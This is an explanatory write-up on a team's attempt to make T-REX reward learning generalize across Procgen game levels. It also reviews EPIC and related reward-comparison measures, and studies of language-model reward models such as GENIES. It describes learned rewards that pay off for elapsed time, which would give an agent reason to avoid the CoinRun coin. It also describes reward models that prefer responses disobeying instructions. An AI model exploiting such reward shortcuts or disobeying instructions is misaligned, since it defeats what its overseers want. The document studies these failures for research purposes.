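For each of the four games, the team recorded 2,000 demonstrations on 2,000 different levels, choosing a saved copy at random each time. Early copies play badly and late ones play well, so the demonstrations cover a range of skill. The team used 1,500 for training and kept 500 for testing. It then trained T-REX on 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 demonstrations, drawn at random from the 1,500, with five random seeds for each number.

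The project ranked these runs by the games' own scores, without human judges, as in the main Atari experiments with T-REX. Errors in human judgment therefore can't explain a bad result, but the project could only test whether a reward model recovers a known score, not whether it captures what people want.

Each Procgen demonstration comes from a different level, whereas Atari demonstrations all show the same game from the same starting point. Increasing the number of Procgen demonstrations from 9 to 1,000 raises the number of possible pairs from 36 to 499,500, but the reward model trains on only 1,000 levels. Procgen agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. A reward model may need fewer, but it's not obvious that 1,000 is enough.

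### How to score a reward model

The team began with two measures. To measure accuracy, it took snippets from two demonstrations and checked whether the reward model gave a higher reward to the one from the higher-scoring run. T-REX trains on the same kind of comparison, so this measure has the same label noise, and even a perfect reward model would be marked wrong on some pairs. The draft includes a note to calculate accuracy over whole demonstrations instead.

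The other measure was the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the predicted and true rewards. The team calculated both Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings. Spearman is arguably fairer to T-REX, which learns only from rankings.

The team then heard that Adam Gleave, a researcher at UC Berkeley, was developing a more robust measure, and he sent them a working paper and the code. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that training an agent on a learned reward and watching it play can mislead, because the agent may fail even though the reward is right, or succeed even though it is wrong. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later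 becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option.

Their method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two reward functions directly. The difficulty is that reward functions can look different and still recommend the same behavior. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does shaping, which assigns each situation a number called its potential and pays the agent for changes in it:

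shaping reward = γ × potential of the next situation − potential of the current situation

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the potential is higher near the coin, for example, the agent gets a bonus for approaching it and a penalty for moving away, so going back and forth earns no more than standing still.

EPIC first converts both reward functions to a standard form in which any shaping cancels out. It then takes a sample of transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and the next situation, and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards:

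EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimizing the learned reward perfectly. This holds even in a new environment where actions have different effects, provided the sample covers the transitions that occur there.

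Makiievskyi and colleagues spent a few days trying to integrate EPIC into their pipeline but did not succeed. They wondered whether their training objective, a variation on snippet accuracy, was not good enough. EPIC's method of cancelling shaping may also have been a more basic obstacle, because it needs the reward for jumps between unrelated situations, including impossible ones. A Procgen game calculates its score as someone plays, so there is no obvious way to look up the true reward for such a jump.

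*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating reward models outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound": a small distance doesn't guarantee that the loss is small compared with the gap between the best and worst policies. So even if the team had got EPIC to work, it might not have settled how well the learned rewards generalized.

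### Decent accuracy, erratic correlations

The team describes its results without giving scores. The reward models had clearly learned something, and their snippet accuracy was decent, but the correlations were inconsistent and some were strongly negative. In a few exploratory runs, new agents trained on the learned rewards played very badly. In the draft, the team does not report whether more demonstrations helped.

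A model can pick the right snippets and still rank whole runs backwards. One possible reason, which the team does not discuss, is that comparisons between equally long snippets cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale. An error in the zero point distorts the totals for whole runs because they differ in length.

Imagine that run A scores 5 points in 100 steps and run B scores 12 in 300. A reward model that matches the game's rewards, except for giving 0.1 too little at every step, would still rank snippets of equal length correctly. But it would give A a total of 5 − 10 = −5 and B a total of 12 − 30 = −18, ranking the better run lower. The size and sign of this per-step error could differ from one seed to the next.

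One of the team's early tricks fits this explanation. When the team replaced each predicted reward with its absolute value, the very negative correlations disappeared. In the example, this changes the totals to 14 for A and 39.6 for B, which restores the order without improving the model. The team saw little justification for the trick and dropped it.

### The "U" shape

The team found a more worrying pattern when it plotted the predicted rewards over sample demonstrations. The models gave negative rewards at the start of a run and gradually higher ones later, so the running total formed a "U" shape. The team concluded that its model was "barely learning anything about the environment" and might just be rewarding later timesteps.

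Such a model could still be fairly accurate if the team drew its test pairs by T-REX's Atari rule, which favors later snippets from better runs. But it would be useless or harmful as a reward for training an agent. Taking the coin in CoinRun ends the level, so an agent that earns more the longer it plays has a reason to avoid the coin.

It was unclear how the model could distinguish early from late points in levels it hadn't been trained on. The team thought the most likely cue was the background, because Procgen draws its backgrounds from a fixed set of images. The background could indicate elapsed time only if its visible part changed during a run, for instance by scrolling.

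The games also contain other clues to how much time has passed. Every CoinRun level starts at the far left, and the player's fish in BigFish grows as it eats. Rewarding a large fish isn't entirely wrong, because a fish gets large by doing what the game rewards. The team was considering removing the backgrounds, which would test its hypothesis but leave these other clues in place.

### Better labels help, but not with penalties

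The team also tried what it called cheating, which was to label snippets by the true reward earned within each one instead of the score of the whole run. This information would be unavailable in practice, but with it the reward models became much better in various games.

This is probably the most informative result in the draft, because the levels were still procedurally generated and only the labels had improved. So at least part of the problem came from the noisy labels that snippets inherit from their runs, rather than from the variety of levels. Accurate labels also make the time shortcut less useful, because a late snippet is ranked higher only if the player scored more in it.

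The one remaining failure was in FruitBot, where the predicted total correctly rose when the player collected fruit but did not fall when the player hit something else. The model had apparently learned that fruit is good and everything else is neutral.

This is enough to reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose each fruit adds 1 point and each non-fruit object subtracts 1. (The game's real penalty is larger, which makes the error worse.) A run with 10 fruit and 4 other objects has a true score of 6, and a run with 8 fruit and nothing else has a true score of 8. If the model counts the other objects as 0, it scores the runs 10 and 8 and ranks the worse run higher. An agent trained on this reward would have no reason to avoid an egg on its way to a melon.

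The team first suspected that the demonstrations were the problem. Trained agents avoid non-fruit objects, so their demonstrations contain few collisions and many successful escapes, which don't affect the score. But the team found this explanation unsatisfying because it had deliberately included weak players, and a fair number of their runs earned negative rewards. Adding more low-quality demonstrations didn't help in preliminary experiments either.

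That leaves a coding error as a serious possibility. The team had rewritten the core of T-REX for Procgen and modified PPO to accept a learned reward. A mistake in the PPO code would affect only the new agents, but one in the T-REX code could also explain the missing penalties and erratic correlations, provided it still let the model learn about fruit. The draft lists a thorough code check among the remedies the team had tried or planned.

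### Did the reward model fail to generalize, or fail to learn?

To show a failure to generalize, the team would have had to report results for both training and test levels. If the correlations were just as bad on the training demonstrations, the model never learned the reward. The missing FruitBot penalties look more like a failure to learn, since they were still missing with accurate labels and extra examples. And if the model was rewarding later timesteps, it had learned the wrong rule, but that rule carried over to new levels quite well.

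The team had started an experiment that could distinguish a generalization problem from a problem with their code or the method. They arranged Procgen levels in a fixed sequence, as in Atari, and planned to test their code on Atari itself. If T-REX worked on fixed sequences but not on varied levels, poor generalization would be the likely cause of the failure. If it failed on both, the team would need to look at their code or the method. They had no solid results yet.

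The new agents' bad play is even harder to interpret because a reward model can do well on recorded runs and still fail to train an agent. McKinney and colleagues later showed this in the HalfCheetah running task, using the same number of comparisons from agents with different amounts of practice. Agents with 8 million timesteps of practice ran better than those with 1 million, but new agents trained on the rewards learned from their behavior ran worse. They suspect that the more practiced agents' clips showed too little bad running for the reward model to guide a beginner well.

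Makiievskyi and colleagues took demonstrations from all stages of training, which should have reduced this problem. But that would not have prevented another problem, which McKinney and colleagues found in a small world with two rooms. The agents that supplied the data mostly stayed in one room, and some reward models mistakenly gave high rewards in the other. New agents trained on a single reward network sometimes earned almost none of the true reward, but those trained on the average of five networks all did at least as well as the agent that had supplied the data.

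The team's 500 test demonstrations came from new levels but from the same saved agents, so they could not reveal such errors outside those agents' behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, defines a reward model's generalization gap as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the behavior of the policy optimized against it.

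The draft covers only experiments with T-REX. In their notes to the project's code, Makiievskyi and colleagues mention two reward-learning architectures but give no results for either.

### Reward models for language

For language models, a reward model scores written responses instead of game screens, and researchers can test it on subjects far from its training data. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts for this purpose in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. For each shift, they trained a reward model to pick the better of two responses to one set of instructions, then tested it on a different set. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

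The results were impressive on the shifts that were simply large. After training on Python programming, a 30-billion-parameter model judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. After training on easy visual-pattern puzzles, it reached 75% on much harder ones.

Other shifts tested whether the model had learned to recognize instruction-following or only something that usually accompanies it. Reward models did much worse on these. When a prompt forbade something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it, they often preferred the disobedient response. They also favored accurate answers when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on these.

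Many of the mistakes matched those of a much simpler rule, which chooses the response with the lower perplexity, the one the original language model predicts better. The reward model's choices matched the rule's on 70% of test examples but were correct on only 66%. As with the "U" shape, a rule that has little to do with the task could account for much of the apparent success. Clymer and colleagues doubt that the models just learned the rule from their training examples, because the rule's accuracy on those examples only weakly predicted how much its mistakes overlapped with the models'. They suggest that features common in ordinary text may be easier for a model to learn, but call their evidence for this weak.

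They also compared several ways of training the reward model on the 15 hardest shifts. The best method performed at about chance level or worse on six of them.

The models in that study are old now, but the problem remains. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes the generalization of existing reward models as "very limited". It considers generalization to new questions, new subject areas and responses from unfamiliar language models, which may differ in length and structure from those in the training data. However, reward models trained on easier tasks can still help language models with harder ones. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), a standard reward model trained on comparisons relied on superficial patterns in a test of known biases, while one that also learned from a larger language model was considerably more robust.

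It is still unclear how much such tests reveal about agents trained with reward models. *RMGAP*, for example, tests preferences about style, such as formality and conciseness, but not whether the highest-scoring models also train better policies. Earlier research it cites found that gains on reward-model benchmarks may not lead to better policies.
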